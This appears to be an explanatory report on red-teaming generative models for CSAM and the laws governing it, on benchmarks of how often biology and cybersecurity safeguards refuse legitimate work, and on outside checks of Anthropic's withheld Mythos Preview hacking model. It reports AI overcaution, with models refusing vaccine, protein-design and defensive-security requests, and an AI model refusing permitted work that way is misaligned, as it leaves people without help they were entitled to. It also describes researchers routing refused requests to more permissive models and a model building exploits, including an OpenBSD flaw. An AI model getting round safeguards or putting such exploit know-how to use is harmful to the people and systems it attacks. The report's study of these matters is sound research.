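When Mithani wrote in September 2025, no federal law protected companies or researchers who tested models for CSAM. NCMEC was the only group the federal government had authorised to handle such material. Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its law on possession, but a state can't excuse anyone from federal law, so a tester there could still face federal prosecution.

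Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, meaning a law that protects good-faith testers from prosecution. Mithani describes this and several weaker alternatives:

| Route | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Some in Congress see it as a favour to big technology companies |
| Published Justice Department policy | A later administration can withdraw it |
| Executive order | A later president can revoke it |
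| Private agreement with the Justice Department | Each company needs its own |

The second route has a precedent in the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law. Before that, people who found security holes had a reason to keep quiet, because reporting a hole could amount to admitting a crime. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a security researcher can often demonstrate a flaw without taking any data, whereas a successful CSAM test produces the material that the law exists to prevent.

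Pfefferkorn has since made the case again in a New York Times article, which, according to Newser's summary, calls for immediate hearings on Grok and a legal safe harbour for responsible testing. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* also calls on states to adopt a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor" and to clarify when an attempt to make CSAM is a crime. If that clarification made the law on attempts stricter, it could endanger testers even when the model refuses their requests, because the record of a refused test looks much like an offender's failed attempt.

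Even if Congress acted, state exceptions like Arkansas's would still be useful, because a Justice Department policy would not bind state prosecutors. A company that tests across the country needs protection under both federal and state law.

### Germany and the people who publish models

A related question in German law is whether people who release a model can be guilty of what its users do with it. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*. Their team included Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors, legal scholars and computer scientists. They began with a simple case in which someone publishes a model and a user deliberately makes CSAM with it. They then considered how liability might depend on the model's purpose, the terms of use and the quality of its content moderation,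 among other details.

They conclude that the user is generally the main offender, but that an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative can also be liable for assisting. Companies themselves can't be liable because German criminal law applies only to individuals. The risk falls on the person legally responsible for the company, not on its ordinary employees.

Criminal liability in Germany requires intent unless a statute specifically makes carelessness a crime, so a developer who never meant to help offenders has considerable protection. However, intent can be "conditional", which roughly means that a person recognised the harm as a real possibility and accepted it. The developer's expertise and features that let users share what they generate can both affect whether the developer's intent counts as conditional.

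This analysis is about publishing models and bears on testing only indirectly, but it suggests that developers have an incentive not to test. A developer who tests a model, finds that it can produce CSAM and releases it anyway has created evidence of knowing about the danger. However, ignorance is a poor defence for an expert. Good moderation should also count in a developer's favour, and a developer can't show that moderation is good without testing it.

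*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* covers only realistic images because German law treats drawings and cartoons more leniently. Its conclusions come from interpreting statutes in hypothetical cases, so German courts may decide differently.

### Testing without making an image

Testers can avoid part of the legal problem by studying something other than the illegal output. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, includes checks on whether a system fails to block harmful requests. A developer can run such a check on the filter alone, with the image generator disconnected, so that a failure produces no image. The result shows whether the filter works, but not what the model would do without it. The model's unfiltered behavior matters more for open-weight models, because users can remove the filter.

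Another approach is to substitute a harmless subject. Thorn shares Thiel's view that a model can combine what it has learned separately about children and about sex. A team that includes Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University studies this kind of combination with innocent pictures. They automatically removed about 94% of the training images that showed a particular concept, such as children, and checked whether the model could still combine that concept with another. The model still produced an image of a child wearing glasses.

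This preliminary result matters because developers might otherwise assume that cleaning a dataset makes testing unnecessary. But the remaining 6% of a large dataset may be many thousands of images, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed them all. Success with glasses also doesn't prove that a model could make abuse images.

In 2026 researchers at MIT and Thorn proposed a method for examining a model without generating images. It inspects the model's internal representations, which are the numbers the model computes while turning a request into a picture. Related ideas often produce similar patterns in these numbers, so an examiner may be able to infer from them what the model has learned.

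An inspection like this gives indirect evidence. A model may have learned a concept that it can't turn into a convincing picture, or have an ability that the inspection misses. To measure how often the method errs, someone has to test it on models whose abilities are already known, and that knowledge may have to come from police or an authorised charity. The examiner also needs the model's parameters, so inspecting a closed model requires the company's cooperation.

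Avoiding images does not remove every legal risk. Once Britain's offence is in force, holding a model built to make CSAM will be a crime even if the examiner never runs it, so examiners of these models will still need a legal defence. Inspection could, however, let many more people help audit ordinary models.

### Could the defence shelter abusers or shut out independent researchers?

Some people fear that abusers would pose as safety workers to get immunity. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and people who have a contract with it. An abuser could not then simply claim to be a researcher after an arrest, and the company would have a record of who was testing and why.

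Her solution requires a contract with the developer, so an auditor can test only when the developer agrees, and the developer may choose the terms. A university group that suspected a company of neglecting child safety would get no protection unless that company hired it. A company's promise not to sue or ban testers would not help either, because a company can't waive the criminal law.

Britain's approach is better, at least in principle. The Secretary of State checks testers in advance and can authorise a charity without the developer's permission. The IWF has the expertise, having handled such images for three decades. But a small academic team may struggle to pay the fees or meet the security conditions, and ministers could refuse an auditor whose findings might embarrass an industry they want to attract. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger. The Act requires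 neither, though the regulations could perhaps provide them.

Letting every researcher generate this material would be unwise. Each additional site that stores it could leak it, and most questions about a model don't require hundreds of laboratories to repeat the same illegal test. It might be better to authorise a few independent bodies to run tests for others. An outside researcher could report a suspicion about a model and receive a written result without possessing any images. Thorn's experience with its partners suggests that this would be slow, but it would let people outside the companies check the companies' claims.

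Legal testing also can't remove the open-source models that many offenders already use, some of which were trained on images of real abuse. Testing a new open-weight model is most useful before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish it.

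## How often do biology and cybersecurity safeguards refuse legitimate work?

A chatbot may refuse lawful questions, such as a vaccine researcher asking how a virus evades the immune system or a security team asking how a piece of malware works. In tests from 2026, false refusal rates ranged from almost zero to more than 90%. The rate depends largely on which company runs the model and whether the user wants something explained or designed.

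### How a label becomes a refusal

Once a company has labelled a model dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, it has to decide which requests count as dangerous and how to stop them. A request can run into trouble at four points:

1. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests by showing it examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that this changes the model's behaviour but leaves its underlying abilities in place.
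2. A classifier scores the request, the answer or both for danger, and the company chooses the score at which it acts. A lower cut-off catches more attackers and more legitimate users.
3. The provider, meaning the company whose servers run the model, blocks anything over the cut-off. The user gets a standard refusal or an answer from a weaker model, as with Claude Fable 5. If the block comes before the model has processed the request, the model can't take the user's explanation into account.
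4. The company may review the account, looking for patterns across many requests, and close it. The Forum warns that it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without also flagging harmless research.

There is little public information about how often account reviews go wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this figure covers every kind of violation and does not show how many of the users were biologists or security researchers.

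### Questions about biology

The largest of the 2026 tests comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tried 542 prompts on 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts and sorted them by who should get an answer:

| Subject of the prompt | Number of prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
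| The most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

Each model received each prompt ten times, and three other AI models judged whether it had given the substance of what the user wanted.

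Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and five models from developers other than Anthropic answered between 95.3% and 97.8%. Only Anthropic's models answered fewer, and the lowest were Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7%. These two models also refused the largest shares of dangerous and dual-use prompts, at 96.4% and 95.5%, whereas the least strict model refused only 5.6%. The harmless prompts that the two models refused were mostly on subjects close to real dangers, such as virology and biosafety, so a biosafety officer would notice the problem much more than a botanist.

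Some of the refusals that earn models high scores on dangerous prompts may also block legitimate work. Marshall and colleagues count refusing a dual-use prompt as correct because the person asking is an unverified member of the public, but they recommend answering the same prompts for verified scientists. Dual-use prompts make up 149 of the 398 prompts that a model must refuse for a perfect score, so more than a third of those refusals would be wrong if the person asking were a verified scientist.

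Companies can tighten safeguards without refusing many more harmless prompts. When the team repeated the test on four models in July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts, up from 45.5% in May, while its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the dangerous and dual-use prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over the same period, so a published refusal rate can be out of date within two months.

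SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that refusing legitimate science is, for now, a minority failure among general-access models. That conclusion is fair for the prompts tested, but the harmless ones were mostly short and conceptual, and scientists also want help with practical work.

### Requests to design something

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on practical requests about proteins. They wrote 141 prompts in 47 sets of three, changing only the target within each set. One set asks for a new protein that binds tightly to a target, which is an ordinary human receptor in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. The team gave each prompt to each model five times.

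On average, the models refused 20.0% of benign requests, 33.6% of borderline ones and 41.8% of dual-use ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models, with one refusing 0.1% of all the requests and another refusing 94.6%. Anthropic's four models refused 43.8% of the benign requests, compared with 12.9% for other developers' models.

Several models took both tests, and their false-refusal rates can be very different:

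| Model | Harmless prompts refused, Marshall and colleagues | Benign design requests refused, Weidener and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 2% or less | 91.5% |

The type of task probably explains much of this. Among benign requests about human proteins with no known biosecurity risk, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of those about predicting a protein's structure but 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme. A design is easier to put to use than an explanation, so the companies may be deliberately stricter about design requests.

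Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts in SecureBio's test but nearly all the benign design requests. A filter between the model and the testers could have caused this, as could differences in scoring. Anyone quoting a single refusal rate for a model should say which test it came from.

Weidener and colleagues also measured how well each model told the risk levels apart, using a standard statistic called Youden's J:

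J = dual-use refusal rate − benign refusal rate

A model that refused every dual-use request and no benign ones would score 1, and one that refused everything would score 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787, although six models refused more requests overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had scored 0.667 because it refused only a third of the benign requests. Both versions refused every dual-use request, so on this test the only effect of the newer version's strictness was to block more legitimate work. Opus 4.7 may still be somewhat safer, for instance against people who disguise their requests, but this test couldn't have detected an improvement over Opus 4.6's 100% refusal rate on dual-use requests.

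The statistic also counts every dual-use refusal as a success, which is questionable because the team deliberately left legitimate research purposes in these prompts. A protein that binds a toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. Some of the refusals behind a high J may therefore have blocked legitimate work. As an unambiguous check, the team wrote 15 more prompts that plainly asked for help with something harmful. Eight models, including all four of Anthropic's, refused these at least 95% of the time, and three refused 1.3% of the time.

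### Research jobs with many steps

Scientists increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out whole jobs by analysing files and running software. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 routine tasks and 46 red-team tasks. The routine tasks came from published research. One is a request an antivenom researcher might make, for small proteins that bind a cobra toxin. The red-team tasks are fictional projects that look like research but contain a hidden hazard.

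The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Each combination attempted each task three times, for 5,136 runs in total. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks.

The red-team tasks were bound to draw fewer refusals, because experts wrote them to look harmless, while the routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen". The difference in refusals suggests that the safeguards respond strongly to wording. It doesn't show how often they would stop real attackers, many of whom may write less carefully than the experts did.

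Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Wintermute and colleagues infer that wording triggers both kinds of refusal, but the correlation would be just as high if some companies were stricter than others and refused more of everything.

The timing of the refusals is better evidence. GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40% of routine tasks before the model could reason about them, and the model declined only another 4%. Filtering this early leaves little chance to determine what a task is for.

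The team then asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, a small improvement on the 13% they rejected when given the tasks as requests. The filters also blocked so many runs that few judgements could be counted. More reasoning may help, but it clearly isn't enough on its own yet.

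Several of these researchers would benefit from looser filters. Patrick Boyle, a co-author who uses AI for bioengineering, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that "my daily experience is one of frustration". SecureBio works on biosecurity, and several AI companies helped fund its benchmark, although it says funders had no part in the design or analysis. The two groups' different outlooks show in what they chose to test, so it helps to have both benchmarks.

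None of the three biology tests measured lost discoveries. They used prompts chosen to probe the safeguards, so a 74% refusal rate on routine tasks doesn't mean that biologists have 74% of their requests refused. A scientist who gets a refusal can reword the question, try another model or read the paper that the task came from. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that a careful company might reasonably refuse some of their routine tasks, though it would then be stricter than the journals that published the methods.

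Refusals do more damage when an agent is working alone, because a single one can end the job. If a safeguard had an independent 5% chance of refusing each step, an agent would finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real refusals aren't independent, because they depend on the subject of the job. A job on a virus may fail at the first step, while one on an innocuous subject may meet no refusals. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of agents on protein-design software in which three of six models refused every task.

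### Students defending computers

The best evidence on cybersecurity comes from requests that people made for their own purposes. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests for AI help from students at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All of the requests were legitimate, since the students had the organisers' permission to defend the systems.

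The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%. Answers too general to be of much practical use were counted as refusals.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. Defenders can hardly avoid these words because they have to understand an attack to stop it. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it). They refused no requests about reading activity logs, which involves little hacking vocabulary.

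The models seem to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones overall, rather than simply matching a list of banned words, though words like "payload" add to the resemblance. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Predictions based on security terms and statements of authority scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning scored 0.827.

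Students who stated their authority, for example by saying that they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other students. They might have been asking for more sensitive things, so the researchers also reworded the refused requests to leave out the statement. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This is good evidence that the statement itself caused some of the refusals, perhaps because attackers often make such claims to trick a model.

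When a request contained both a security term and a statement of authority, the models refused half the time. Judging from the published percentages, only about 5% of all requests contained the security terms and around ten had both features, so this refusal rate is weak evidence.

A claim of authority is unreliable because a criminal can type the same sentence. But if the claim makes a refusal more likely, honest users learn to leave out context that might have been useful. Giving such context doesn't seem to help much in biology either. When Weidener and colleagues told five models that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, the two Claude models still refused every borderline and dual-use request.

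All three models in the cybersecurity study date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them and changed their filters, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest. Defenders are still hard to tell from attackers by their words, because both discuss the same things.

### Newer figures from the companies

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and stricter than ideal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over to the weaker Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

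The two results are compatible. Artificial Analysis tested many kinds of work, so refusals on a few subjects had little effect on its average. A company could truthfully publish a low overall refusal rate for a model that was almost useless to virologists.

Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, found that nearly every session on his account switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 at the start. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reports that even a greeting could trigger the switch. This looks like a malfunction, since it's hard to see what hazard a greeting could contain.

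Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its August announcement, reports that an update cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. How much this helps a user depends on how many handovers they had before. Someone who had 40 questions a week handed over would now have about six, while someone who had one a month might not notice.

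The improvement is less clear for cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5. The company says it chose a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyber operations, and it expects the classifiers to keep blocking some benign uses.

Other developers' results on SecureBio's harmless prompts are better. In the developer's own results, published in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam answered 97.2% of these prompts, so its false-refusal rate was at most 2.8%. The rates for the 12 models compared with it ranged from 0% to 2.3%. On the harder agent tasks, LatchBio found that xAI's Grok 4.6 struck the best balance of any model it had tested between stopping red-team tasks and completing routine ones.

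### Why a good safeguard refuses mostly legitimate requests

Even an accurate safeguard will refuse far more legitimate requests than malicious ones if attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and the safeguard stops 90% of those and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest.

It therefore stops 90 malicious requests. It also refuses 5% of 999,900 legitimate ones, which is 49,995. That is about 555 legitimate refusals for every malicious request it stops. The general formula is:

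Legitimate refusals per malicious request stopped = (false-refusal rate × legitimate requests) ÷ (share of malicious requests stopped × malicious requests)

The result changes greatly with the false-refusal rate, even if the safeguard always stops the same 90 malicious requests:

| False-refusal rate | Legitimate requests refused | Legitimate refusals per malicious request stopped |
|---|---|---|
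| 20% | 199,980 | 2,222 |
| 5% | 49,995 | 555 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 111 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 11 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 1.1 |

An 85% reduction like the one Anthropic reported for Fable 5 would lower a 5% rate to 0.75% and the ratio from 555 to about 83.

A safeguard that refuses 555 legitimate requests for every malicious one can still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm it prevents. If each false refusal wastes ten minutes, 49,995 of them waste about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's full-time work. Preventing an epidemic would easily justify that loss, but blocking the 90 malicious requests would not if they came from people who could never have carried out their plans, or who got the same answer from another model a minute later.

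The second possibility is realistic. In SecureBio's test, the least strict model alone usually answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct or useful. But SecureBio estimates that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A strict company can protect the public only from what its own model adds beyond those alternatives, which may be a lot for a new model and very little for an old one.

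The example is also limited to one request per person. An attacker who makes ten attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are rarely independent, and repeated refusals may lead the company to review the account.

Such a review needs much more evidence than a single refusal. In the example, only 90 of the 50,085 refused requests, or about 0.2%, are malicious. A company that closed accounts after a single refusal would nearly always punish an innocent user.

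### A Lassa vaccine and Anthropic's banned accounts

Lassa fever, a viral disease, has recently resurged in Nigeria, and the federal government called on researchers to develop vaccines. A Nigerian researcher whose laboratory designs vaccines using phages (viruses that infect bacteria) decided to respond. The researcher planned to use the genomes of Lassa strains circulating in the country to identify fragments of the virus that the immune system could learn to recognise.

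The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to help with the steps. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and limited what they provided. DeepSeek helped design the fragments, and the researcher is now ready to attach them to phages and test them as a vaccine.

The benchmarks make this story plausible. Lassa virus is on the US list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that people need registration and security clearance to handle. Weidener and colleagues put proteins from organisms on that list in their dual-use group. Claude models refused every request in the group and GPT-5.5 refused 87.7%, while the two DeepSeek models refused 1.3% or less.

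This is one person's account, and it doesn't include the exact requests or the model versions. Rewording the requests might have worked. It is also not yet known whether the vaccine works. The project continued, so the refusals seem to have done little more than delay it. But they also did nothing for biosecurity, because the researcher got the help from a less strict model. The researcher supports safeguards in principle but worries that they most hinder people studying diseases endemic to poorer countries.

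Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In one, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research meant to make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

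Another scientist was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the scientist spent weeks using weaker ones. Anthropic thinks these gave only limited help with planning and data analysis.

The classifiers let through most of the work in the other three cases. One user had Opus 5 draft an application to study how poxviruses evade the immune system, and two others worked on toxins, apparently for medical purposes. Anthropic says this was intentional, because the classifiers are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts whose research might equally lead to medicines.

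Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", which is more careful than Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, which makes the cases sound like foiled plots. The users were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service and had hidden their location. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic gives this as the reason for the ban, so it might have banned those users whatever they were studying.

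The chikungunya case still strongly supports having safeguards. Making a virus spread more easily is dangerous whatever the motive, and the military connection justified looking further. Yet Anthropic accepts that similar research could lead to better vaccines. Because a classifier can't reliably tell what an expert in such a field intends, the company concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through access programmes for trusted users.

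The blocked chikungunya researchers also had access to other models. They were using Claude through another firm's platform, which its developer had set up to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days, and the research continued. The bird flu scientist is the only one of the five for whom Anthropic describes a clear benefit from its classifiers, and even then they only weakened the help the scientist got and did not stop the work.

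## Can outsiders check a model its maker calls too dangerous to release?

A developer that doesn't trust its filters can keep a whole model from the public. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at breaking into computers. Anthropic chose the few outsiders who could test that claim. A British government institute tested the model and found it more capable than any it had seen before, but most security researchers have had to rely on other people's results.

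### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Mythos Preview, says the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people.

Anthropic's own researchers supplied the technical evidence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe testing models on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had already repaired. The earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers also ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step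 once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning. A model's dangerous hacking ability is most worrying if it helps people who couldn't have done the work themselves. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name exploit-building as a main reason for the restricted release. Attackers need an exploit, whereas defenders can often repair a flaw without one.

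Anthropic let selected organisations use the model for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

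These partners used Mythos Preview to examine their own software and open-source code, not to audit the model, though they learned about it in the process.

### What partners could say

At first, the partners couldn't freely share even that, because their agreements with Anthropic contained confidentiality terms. Anthropic says the partners had requested these terms because they were sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the company to object, arguing that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about an urgent cyber risk.

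Anthropic loosened the terms in mid-May, about five weeks after the announcement. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that partners could now generally reveal their involvement and share findings, tools and code as they saw fit. They could tell other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists or the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure norms, which give a software maker time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

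If Anthropic's account is right, the partners' own caution caused much of the secrecy. Software companies have always had reasons to keep quiet about unrepaired flaws, no matter how the tool that found them is labeled. But some of the secrecy also covered how well the tool worked, which outsiders needed to know to judge the label.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had made a similar decision seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that produced unusually fluent text for its time, and warned that people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company at first published only a much smaller version, then released larger ones in stages while outside researchers studied possible misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

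Some outsiders built their own replicas of GPT-2. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published one the size of the full model. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and had to reconstruct the training data because OpenAI had not released it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also built a replica but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI and others.

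OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning may still have been reasonable, since misuse of a text generator is hard to spot and the delay gave people time to prepare. But two graduates rebuilt the model within six months, so withholding it didn't delay access for long, and once their replica was public, anyone could judge the danger.

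Nobody could rebuild Mythos Preview on a student's budget. But Anthropic's claims are easier to test than OpenAI's were, because experts can usually tell whether software has a particular flaw.

### What people could check without the model

Ten days after the announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the public had seen only the model's successes. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but not how often the model's unfiltered output flagged sound code as vulnerable. A tool that raises thousands of false alarms needs many skilled people to sort through them, so the model's value to attackers and defenders depends heavily on its false alarm rate.

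Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but their larger objection was that a private company was deciding on its own which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics and civil-society researchers.

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since more than 99% of the flaws it had found had not yet been fixed. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of documents describing some of the flaws and exploits. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and compare it with the published one. A match proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but it doesn't show how many attempts had failed or how much human help the model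 had.

Outsiders could check the repaired flaws straight away. The best-known was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Computers exchange data in numbered pieces, and a receiver can report which ranges of numbers have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but didn't check the start. It compared numbers by subtracting them, and an attacker could make the subtraction overflow by sending a start value about 2^31 away from the real numbers. OpenBSD then treated the value as both lower than one number and higher than another, which should have been impossible, and crashed when it tried to write to an invalid memory address.

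The developer Simon Willison found the fix in OpenBSD's public code. It added a check on the start value, among lines that were about 27 years old. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) concluded that Anthropic's caution was probably justified, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is also a great way to create buzz.

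A more sceptical result came from AISLE, a security firm with a competing system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving other models the code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, most of them open-weight, recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and one identified the OpenBSD flaw in full. Schneier and Lie cite this as a replication of many of Anthropic's examples, but the task was much easier because Fort had already picked out the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole projects for it.

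Fort later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one model recognised it as safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. These results are better evidence for Schneier and Lie's point about false alarms than for the idea that cheap models can replace Mythos.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them on building exploits. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. If other developers had kept to that trend, restricting the model's release would have given defenders a head start of roughly the same length.

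Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

### The British government's test

Many of the scores in such reviews come from organisations that had access. The most independent of these is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that wrote its own tests and ran them on Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test, the simpler of which required the model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

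The harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

AISI's test is strong evidence that the label wasn't just marketing, but weaker evidence about real attacks, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for triggering security alerts. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The test also didn't measure false alarms in ordinary code, which Schneier and Lie had asked about.

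Outside testers also need to know which version of a model they have. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, the increase could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

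OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the older Mythos Preview. Some people argued from this that Mythos was nothing special. Epoch AI points out that the comparison used an early internal version of Mythos, and that Project Glasswing's partners had the stronger version.

### What defenders found and fixed

The partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026. Cloudflare, which helps run a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

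Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It published fuller figures for these, again for high and critical flaws only:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security experts had checked them | 1,752 |
| They proved to be real | 1,587 |
| They were still high or critical after the check | 1,094 |
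| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a check because the maintainers had asked for everything at once.

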